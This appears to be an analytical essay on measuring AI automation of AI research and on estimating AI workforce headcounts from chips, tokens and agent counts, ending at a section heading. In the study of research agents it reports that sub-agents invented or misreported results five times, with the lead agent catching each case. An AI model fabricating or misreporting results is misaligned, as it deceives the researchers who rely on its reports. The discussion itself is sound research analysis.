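Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, which range from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no human involvement.

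At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it can complete most of the task from start to finish with a high-level prompt and human supervision. An AL5 system would find the problem itself, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

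At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, but a person still decides what to ask for. Claude's role is closer to that of a contractor who gets a short brief and delivers most of the job. A person who leads a research project usually chooses its aims as well, so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude chose the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

The share can also rise much faster than Claude's ability. Suppose a task counts as AL4 if Claude can do at least 75% of it alone, and Claude could do 70% of a typical task in February and 80% in August. All typical tasks would then move up to AL4 after a fairly small improvement.

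Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The models might rate the work too generously, and they may miss human decisions that nobody wrote down. If a researcher rejects three bad ideas over lunch and then asks Claude to carry out the fourth, a model given only the written record will credit Claude with nearly all the work.

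Other measures would not need a rater. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on things like chips instead of people. This share should rise as AI replaces human labor, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for training.

### Faster research, but how much faster?

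Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is more cautious than the index might suggest. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a quarter of the work goes five times as fast because Claude leads it, another 65% goes one and a half times as fast because Claude collaborates, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The total time falls to

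0.25/5 + 0.65/1.5 + 0.10 ≈ 0.58

of what it was. Research then goes about 1.7 times as fast, even though AI plays a large part in 90% of it.

Staff estimates are higher. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Writing four times as much code does not necessarily produce the next model four times as fast, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

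METR also objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Forecasts that use this unit have the same problem, because a forecaster who waits for a complete automated researcher may miss a large acceleration from many partial ones.

The most recent outside evidence is METR's assessment for October, in which benchmark scores rose at close to twice the earlier rate. But METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

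### An outside test on unpublished papers

Neither company's figures show whether an agent can take an open research question and answer it well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

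Developers had previously tested AI-written papers by submitting them to conferences, and reviewers had accepted a few. But acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differs from the data they started with. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional credit for experiments. They could search the web, start sub-agents and get reviews from AI tools.

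The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 study collaborators who made a prediction, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

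The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within its first 14 hours and then claimed that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

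The agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To check whether a different model and scaffold would help, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a dataset that had changed in the real world. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again contributed nothing new.

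Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. But the GPT-5.6 Sol run showed much the same faults, and the AI reviewers independently found many of those faults.

The test also did not use the strongest models. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only later. The results are therefore good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about later ones.

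A more serious doubt is whether AI progress depends on this kind of research. Much of that progress may come from improving a metric someone has already chosen, such as how quickly a small language model trains. Agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks. If these tasks account for most progress, an AI that cannot write a good NeurIPS paper could still greatly speed up AI development. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

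### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Aschenbrenner assumes this ability in his unit, since a copy of a star researcher would have the star's taste. OpenAI's intern needs much less of it because people choose its tasks.

Suppose one idea in 50 works, and a company has enough chips to test 100 ideas. If it picks them at random, it will find about two that work. If its researchers can discard four-fifths of the bad ideas before testing, without losing any good ones, it will find about nine. If it instead adds a million automated researchers who propose ideas of the same average quality but cannot tell good ones from bad, it will still find about two.

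Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this ability. It compared the next step a model proposed during a research session with the step the human researcher chose. The best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026, according to gentic.news.

Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project. In Anthropic's comparison, a person had already started the session and decided what it was about. The agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues made sensible choices at the start but failed when the first results were disappointing and they needed a new plan. A model could therefore do well on Anthropic's measure and still waste months on the wrong project.

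Research taste is also hard to train, because a developer may have to wait months to learn whether a research direction was good. Choosing a direction is therefore one of the tasks with hard-to-verify results that Amodei worries about.

### Checking results and running experiments

An automated researcher that works with little supervision must also detect errors in its results. Suppose a company's agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work. Their checks pass 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. The company will get 45 real discoveries and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its apparent successes are real. If the checks passed only 1% of the bad ideas, more than four-fifths would be real.

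A false result does more damage when agents build on it, and many fast agents could start hundreds of projects that rely on it before a person had repeated the original experiment.

Agents can already do some of this checking. In the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught the error each time. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden unfavorable results to get a better grade. The agents were much worse at judging whether their experiments supported their conclusions and whether anyone would find those conclusions interesting.

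If AI reviewers could reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better automated researchers. The reviewers in this test consistently rejected the two bad papers, though the agents' own reviewer mostly rated them "Weak Reject", and the human verdicts were harsher. But the test included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have got both right.

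Counting in this unit also assumes enough experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. An agent can propose a new way to train a model in minutes, but the training run that tests it may take days and thousands of chips. OpenAI provided some evidence that its researchers have more experiments to run than its chips allow. In August, it restricted work on Astra, and in the following week the computing allocated to experiments with that class of model fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that week. More automated researchers would increase demand for these chips, both to run their experiments and to run the researchers themselves.

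### Less breadth, more judgment

An automated researcher can be much narrower than a drop-in remote worker. It doesn't need to know tax law, calm an angry customer or produce an animation. Its work consists largely of code, data and written results, so it can learn about a project from its records instead of from colleagues. An AI could therefore fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and still be good at AI research.

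Many remote workers can rely on someone else to decide what is worth doing. A freelancer who designs a floor plan gets a brief, and her client tells her whether the result is acceptable. A researcher often has to choose a question without knowing whether it has an answer, and then decide whether several failed attempts mean that the idea is wrong or that she tested it badly.

OpenAI's intern is an easier goal than a remote worker or an independent researcher, because it doesn't need the full breadth of the first or the judgment of the second. Reaching it is therefore weak evidence that the other two are close. Getting from the intern to an automated researcher also takes more than the ability to do longer tasks. An agent that works for three months on a question someone else has chosen is still an intern by OpenAI's definition if a person has to direct it. An agent that picks good questions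 could be a valuable researcher even if each of its experiments took only a day.

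## Counting AI workers: from chips and running agents to headcounts

Forecasters who write of millions of AI workers usually get the number by division. They estimate how many tokens a set of chips can produce in an hour, and divide by the number of tokens they think an hour of human work is worth:

workers = tokens produced per hour / tokens one human-hour is worth

The answer is a number of human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI running that matches one person working at normal speed.

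Outsiders can estimate a company's token production to within about a factor of ten from reports of how many chips it has and how many people use its models. They know much less about how many tokens equal an hour of human work. Published values range from a few thousand to a million, so two forecasters who agree on the number of chips can still differ more than a hundredfold on the number of workers.

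### The sum behind 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner expected enough chips by 2027 to run perhaps 100 million automated researchers. In the notes to *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he counts chips in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and assumes that companies will have the equivalent of "10s of millions" of them. A figure of 30 million fits his total.

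An A100 cost about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost customers about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens. The fleet would therefore produce

30,000,000 × 33,000 ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 tokens an hour. Dividing a trillion tokens an hour by 6,000 gives about 170 million workers, or about 80 million if the company keeps half its chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner rounds these to 200 million and 100 million.

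An employee works about eight hours a day, so 80 million human-equivalents running around the clock would work as many hours as 240 million employees. Some forecasters multiply by this factor of three at the end, while others include it from the start by dividing a full day's tokens by the tokens equivalent to an eight-hour working day. Headcounts from the two groups are not comparable without correcting for this difference.

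The sum also assumes that a token from the best model will cost about as much in 2027 as it did in 2024, although the model will be far better. Under the scaling laws that Aschenbrenner uses, a model trained with a hundred times more compute is about ten times larger and needs about ten times more computing for each token. He expects better algorithms to cancel this out, and points out that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release. Without those gains, tokens would become ten times more expensive, and the half fleet would run 8 million researchers.

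The number of tokens assumed per human-hour affects the headcount even more. Aschenbrenner sets it at 6,000, which assumes that an AI can do an hour's work in about as many words as pass through a person's head in that time. If the AI needs a million tokens instead, the half fleet still produces half a trillion tokens an hour but amounts to only 500,000 workers.

### What OpenAI could already run in 2025

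In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. Epoch used this range to work out how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily token production in two ways. The first started from the chips OpenAI had for running models, which seemed equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a later Nvidia chip. Epoch thought these could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, depending on the size of GPT-5 and how efficiently the chips ran it. The second started from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who use the models through their own software, that came to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

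Epoch then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a human working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. This estimate treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a human one. The METR tasks imply that GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day's work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

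Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour comes to 24 trillion a day. If Epoch is right, OpenAI alone was producing nearly that many two years before his date. At 6,000 tokens an hour per person, that output was equivalent to about 130 million people working around the clock, though most of the tokens were ChatGPT messages. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he meant tokens from a much better model. But token output nearly reached his figure early without producing the automated researchers he predicted, so the forecast now depends mostly on how much work a token can do.

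Forecasters can avoid counting tokens by comparing chips with the brain. A common estimate is that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. Dividing OpenAI's inference compute by this figure gives only about 100,000 workers, some 60 to 70 times fewer than Epoch's median. Epoch puts the gap at about 500 times, which does not fit its own figures. The method is weak because it assumes the right software, and nobody knows whether AI models will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do.

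### Five methods, five answers

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong essay written shortly after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, compares several such methods for estimating how many copies of the first AGI a developer could run. Most of the estimates assume that the developer has only about as much computing power as it used for training.

The most pessimistic method assumes that the compute needed to generate a token rises in proportion to the compute used for training. A developer with a thousand times more chips then trains a model that needs a thousand times more compute per token, so the number of AI workers it can run stays the same. Using GPT-3's ratio of training compute to compute per token, this method gives about 8,000 to 90,000 workers in any year. The essay treats this method as the hardest to justify.

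If the cost of a token stays flat instead, as Aschenbrenner assumes, every extra chip adds workers. The essay estimates that OpenAI was producing 9 million tokens a second in 2024. It counts one person as about 13 tokens a second, a deliberately high figure to cover writing, thinking and speaking, which gives 675,000 copies of GPT-4. If the number of copies grows at the pace training runs were growing, about fourfold a year, it reaches 125 million in 2027 and 6 billion in 2030.

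The brain comparison gives 449,000 workers for 2027, and the flat-cost method gives nearly 300 times as many for the same year. A fourth method assumes that a leading company might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s in 2030, and guesses that each could produce 2.56 tokens a second with a model 100 times larger than GPT-4. This gives 20 million to 225 million workers, depending on how many tokens a second are counted as equal to one person. The fifth method adjusts all of these estimates for the amount of work done per token.

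*Counting AGIs* concludes that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving estimates towards the higher end. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because three of the first four methods use the same range of values for human thinking, reading and typing, and an error in those values would shift all three estimates together.

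One reader objected to counting only one developer's chips. The reader argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid everyone else for cloud computing and use the earnings to rent more. The relevant number would then soon be how many workers the world's chips could run. The essay had argued that rival developers and national security rules would keep most of those chips out of the company's reach, but the reader pointed out that chips rented by a rival would still run AI workers. A count of one developer's chips is useful for estimating how fast its research could go, while a count of the world's chips is useful for estimating the effect on wages.

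### Trading copies for speed

A developer can also use the same chips to run fewer workers at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from Jacob Steinhardt, who estimated that a developer could replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, 125 copies become one that is 25 times faster.

One fast copy does only a fifth as much work as the 125 slow ones, because trading copies for speed always divides the total work by k, which is 5 here. A developer would accept this loss only for work that is hard to divide among copies, such as debugging.

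Aschenbrenner seems to count the models' initial speed twice when he concludes that the company could have a million researchers at about 100 times human speed. He supposes that the models already run at about five times human speed. A copy that thinks five times faster than a person counts as five human-equivalents, so his 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies. Applying the rule for trading copies for speed to those 20 million gives 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which together do the work of 20 million people.

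Running more copies of a model at once makes each copy slower because of how chips produce tokens. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from its memory. If it writes the next token for hundreds of copies at once, it reads the weights only once for all of them. But each copy's context also takes up memory, and the chip has to read that too, so each step takes longer as copies are added.

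In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) works through an example with 1,000 specialized chips, of a kind that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, and a very large model whose weights take up 5 terabytes.

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | One model per chip, 440 copies on each | One model per ten chips, ten copies on each group |
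| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times faster, but the fleet produces about 93% less in total. That loss is larger than Steinhardt's rule implies, under which a thirtyfold speed-up would cut total output by a factor of five or six. Combining the fleet's largest headcount with its highest speed would overstate its output by a factor of 30, because the fleet can't have both at once.

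Dean expects the leading company to choose something in between. He forecasts 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. (His summary gives about a million copies, at 50 times human speed.) The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, because running more of them would leave less for their experiments, which take up 35% by then.

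Dean's numbers are much smaller than Aschenbrenner's, mostly because the two use different units. Dean counts copies, and describes the early 2027 fleet as 300,000 copies running at around 20 times human speed. He assumes a person thinks at about ten words a second, which makes the fleet equivalent to about 6 million people. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute per person, the same fleet would be equivalent to about 41 million. By the end of 2027 it would be producing almost a trillion tokens an hour, the same as Aschenbrenner's whole fleet.

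### Memory and long contexts

The 440 copies on each of Dean's chips have contexts averaging 20,000 tokens. Each context uses about 25 gigabytes, and together they fill the 11 terabytes left free by the weights and other uses. Agents often need much longer contexts. If every copy had a context of a million tokens, each would use 50 times as much memory and the chip could hold only eight copies, unless developers found a more compact way to store contexts.

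Epoch AI estimated how many agents could run on the chips shipped through 2027, starting with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It combined this with tests of how quickly chips serve models and with the cost of an agent-hour. It estimated that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models, which anyone can download and run. A forecaster can therefore raise the headcount more than tenfold by assuming that the agents use a weaker model.

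The range is a number of running agents, so it has to be converted into human workers to be compared with a population. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. If 6,000 tokens equal an hour of human work, one agent does the work of 30 people, and even the low end of the range is equivalent to almost a billion people. If an hour of human work equals a million tokens instead, one agent does less than a fifth of a person's work, and the low end is equivalent to 6 million people.

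Counting chips by their raw speed misses some of the recent growth in capacity to run AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an index that Epoch built to compare how much agent work different chips can do. The index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and that the chip processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold on this measure, but only 2.6-fold in raw computing speed. Much of the difference came from Nvidia's newer chips, such as the GB300, which can handle eight times as much of this work as the previous-generation H200.

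A forecaster should not extend that growth for many years, because Epoch expects the next chip, the VR200, to bring a gain of only about 2.2 times. The index also measures potential output. When Epoch checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the calculated output. For this reason alone, a headcount based on calculated capacity could be double the correct figure, although that error is small compared with the uncertainty about a human-hour.

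### Why longer reasoning can mean fewer workers

Since 2024, developers have improved models partly by letting them generate more tokens before they answer. This can reduce the number of AI workers a given set of chips can run, because each job uses more tokens while the chips produce the same number.

*Counting AGIs* handles this with a quantity it calls capabilities per token. If a model needs 1,000 tokens for every one that a person would need, the value is 0.001. Writing c for it, the number of workers becomes

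workers = c × tokens produced per hour / tokens one human-hour is worth

The essay prints the formula with c on the wrong side of the division, but its table is correct. For 2030, the chip-based method gives about 50 million workers who read and think at human reading speed. If c is 0.001, the count falls to about 50,000, fewer than many large companies employ.

Agents use tokens in ways that a person's inner monologue does not. Quartz reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary code reasoning and chat. An agent may call the model dozens of times for one task. ITPro's *AMD hops on the agentic bandwagon at Advancing AI 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that about 60% of the cost of an agent's task goes into refining its answers. People also check their work, but they don't usually have to reread the whole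 project each time.

Aschenbrenner knew that future models would use more tokens, but argued that he had already allowed for this by assuming 100 tokens for every minute of human work. That assumption holds only if the model reasons about as concisely as a person. If Epoch's estimate is correct, GPT-5 used roughly 17 to 170 times as many tokens as he assumed on METR's one-hour tasks.

Long reasoning is still worth having because a model may be unable to do a job without it. A developer who could run 100 million copies of a chatbot, none of which could do research, would gain a great deal by running 100,000 researchers instead. *Counting AGIs* concludes that reasoning could bring AGI sooner but make its first population smaller. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whom the essay cites, had similarly argued that the first AI able to do every task might need so much computing power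 that the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one.

A small headcount of this kind could grow. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, and if that continued, a worker that was 1,000 times too expensive would become affordable in under three years, even without more chips. A worker that uses many tokens can still be inexpensive. In Epoch AI's example, an hour of debugging by GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens, while an engineer would have cost $50 to $100. Employers would want many more such workers than the chips could supply.

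The value of c also depends on the job, so one fleet can have several headcounts. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the world's "digital employees" at 6.8 million. The post suggests they could match 68 million to 680 million people when writing code and documents, because they do this 10 to 100 times faster. They are no faster than people, and may be slower, when clicking through menus in ordinary office software, where agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. An estimate of how many office workers these agents could replace should therefore start nearer to 6.8 million than to 680 million.

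### Tokens that agents only reread

A headcount can also be based on real usage data instead of calculations about chips, but this data is hard to convert into an amount of work. Companies often report tokens processed, which include those a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent reads the same text many times.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its context at each one. The model processes the whole context again at every step, so by the end it has processed about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 were added. At 6,000 tokens per human-hour, the added tokens equal about 17 hours of work, and the processed tokens equal more than 800.

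The effect is large in practice. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens there and people used 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, text the system had already processed and kept in memory, so at most about 1.1 trillion were new. A call center consultancy found that 96% of the input to its own coding agents was old conversation.

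Agents' usage on OpenRouter had grown 14-fold since February, compared with 2.8-fold for people's usage, and cached tokens made up nearly all of the difference. Converting that growth into a headcount would greatly overstate the number of new AI workers, because most of it came from agents rereading earlier text. Cached tokens take little compute to process, but they occupy scarce memory, so they still limit how many agents can run.

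This is also a reason to be careful with Epoch's comparison between OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day and Google's 35 trillion. Google reported tokens processed, and if many of those were input tokens, the two companies' output may have been less similar than it looks.

### What companies count

Some companies count agents instead of tokens. OpenAI's August 2026 figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is an example. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, whatever the agent produces. At that average, a team of ten researchers would run agents for 248 hours each working day, equivalent to about ten agents running around the clock.

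An agent-workday can represent very different amounts of human work, so the total doesn't mean that the team has 31 extra colleagues. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds a full agent-workday but may only save a researcher from checking a screen a few times. Another might spend eight hours on a bug and fail to fix it. A third might finish a week of human work in one hour and add only an eighth of an agent-workday.

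Anthropic's figure of 30,000 concurrent agents is the number running at one moment, while OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run over a day. If Anthropic kept 30,000 agents running around the clock, the total would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day. If 30,000 were only an afternoon peak, the total would be much lower.

Neither figure necessarily rises when agents get better. Suppose Anthropic runs 30,000 agents that take two hours per task on average, so together they finish 15,000 tasks an hour. If a new model needs only one hour per task, 15,000 agents can do the same work, and the headcount halves. People would probably give the faster agents more to do, but the count can still fall when agents improve and rise when they get stuck, which makes it a poor measure of labor.

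Companies that make or test hardware use similar units. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI systems, ranks chips by Agents per Megawatt, the largest number of agents that a system can serve for each megawatt of power. This is a sensible way to compare data centers when electricity is scarce, but it isn't meant to show whether the agents finish their work.

Other firms have tried to make their agents look more like a workforce, as McKinsey does by listing its agents beside its human staff. The number of agents on such a list depends on what the firm treats as one agent. If 500 consultants use the same set of instructions for preparing charts at the same time, a firm might count one agent or 500. It could also give a single task to five agents with different names. Readers cannot add the number of agents to the number of staff because agents have no natural unit equivalent to a person.

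Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, counts AI work in "agentic work units". Counting pieces of work is closer to measuring output than counting hours or agents, but the count is informative only if the pieces are similar in size. If looking up a delivery date and settling a dispute over a large order each count as one unit, the company can double its total by answering more questions about deliveries.

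### More activity than output

To convert a count of running agents into labor saved, a company must know how often the agents succeed and how much time people spend on them. Suppose 30,000 agents each spend one hour on a task that would take a person five hours, and half of them succeed. An average attempt replaces two and a half hours of human work, before anyone checks it. If checking takes one hour, each attempt saves 1.5 hours, and the fleet saves the labor of 45,000 people. If checking takes two and a half hours, the fleet saves no labor, though the company would still report 30,000 concurrent agents.

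Software development is the best place to look for this gap, because programmers adopted agents early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

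Some of the extra activity may have value that doesn't show up in releases, such as better tests or internal tools. A release can also contain more than it used to. But producing software also requires deciding what to build, reviewing changes and making sure they work together, and if these steps don't speed up, the extra code has to wait. Downloads also depend on what users want. If a developer publishes three apps instead of one, the same people may choose among them.

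A forecaster who used coding activity to count programmers would therefore add up to 180 AI workers for every 100 people. For the same developers, one who used releases would add 30, and one who used downloads might add hardly any.

Businesses in general show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Tom's Hardware also cites, 40% of respondents from large organizations said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence than the releases, because profits may take more than a year to respond and companies can pass savings on to their customers.

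The strictest method counts only agents that could hold a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. By that test, the number of AI workers Epoch could have hired was zero, regardless of how many copies it could run. Its estimate of 7 million digital workers from the year before is compatible with this result because it covered only the tasks that AI could already do. A manager can assign those tasks to thousands of agents but still needs people for the rest of each job.

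## How quickly each kind of AI labor would compound

A headcount measures AI labor at one moment. AI labor compounds only if some of what the workers produce is used to create more or better AI workers. A thousand agents that answer customer letters may cost the same to run as a thousand that improve AI software, but the two groups add to next year's AI workforce in different ways and at different speeds.

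| Unit | What the labor produces | How that leads to more AI labor | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Paid office work | Revenue buys chips, which run more workers | Adoption by employers; building chips and data centers |
| Country of geniuses | Scientific discoveries | New tools speed up later discoveries, and a few improve chips or AI | Experiments |
| AI organization | Whatever the organization does | Profits or discoveries, with less human management | Coordination |
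| Automated researcher | Better AI software | The same chips run more or better researchers | Experiment compute |

The speed of compounding depends on both the length of each trip around the loop and the gain from it. If each trip makes the workforce 20% more productive, monthly trips raise productivity about ninefold in a year, while one yearly trip raises it by 20%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this length the generation time and describes it as a neglected parameter. The paper also argues that growth without limit in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

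### Remote workers: revenue and chips

A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many AI workers, which should bring in almost twice as much revenue. That revenue pays for more chips. The company also has twice as much computing power for training, so its next AI workers should be better. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes this loop and presents the evidence for it as stronger than the evidence for a loop through better algorithms.

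Suppose a company has a million AI workers that each earn $10,000 a year after running costs. If the chips for one worker cost $20,000, a year's earnings pay for 500,000 more workers, and the workforce grows by 50% a year. This assumes new chips are running a year after the company orders them. If they take three years, growth settles at about 30% a year. It slows further if AI workers already fill the best-paid jobs and new ones earn less.

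Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that each year AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. But so far investors rather than customers have paid for most of the spending in this loop. Chip purchases can therefore exceed what AI workers earn for as long as investors expect the earnings to come, and can collapse if investors change their minds, even if the workers are useful.

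Employers have been slow to see results from AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Local opposition can also stall data center construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

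AI workers could shorten the loop by working on the slow step. 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to assign hundreds of millions of them to speeding up chip production. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between AI designing better chips and AI helping to make more of them. Both loops take longer than a software loop because factories have to make the chips before anyone can run more AI on them.

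### Geniuses: discoveries and experiments

The labor of Amodei's country of geniuses compounds only through some of its discoveries. A better microscope shortens the next biology project, and a better material for chips eventually lets the country run more copies. A cure for a disease may be worth more than anything a remote worker does, but it does not produce another genius. The country could therefore transform medicine while its own labor hardly compounded.

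The largest estimate of growth in AI research labor comes from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and companies have about 2.5 times more inference compute each year, so the number of equally able AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. If improvements made after the main training run also continue, it could grow 75-fold. Forethought expects AI research to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it matches total human research effort.

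A good part of the 25-fold growth comes from buying chips. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, which is one reason that models of a given ability have become cheaper to run, and better training algorithms have contributed about threefold a year. If chip supply stopped growing, most of the 25-fold growth would stop too. Forethought expects slower progress ahead, with companies able to increase training compute another 10,000-fold and improve algorithms 1,000-fold over a decade. Combined, that is about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold until now.

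Extra thinking also helps some sciences more than others. Forethought expects the greatest speed-up in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and a smaller one in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

People's decisions would be slow too. Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A country of geniuses that needed a regulator's approval for each new drug would often have the opposite problem, because it would have an answer ready in minutes and then wait months for the regulator.

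### Organizations: less management, more coordination

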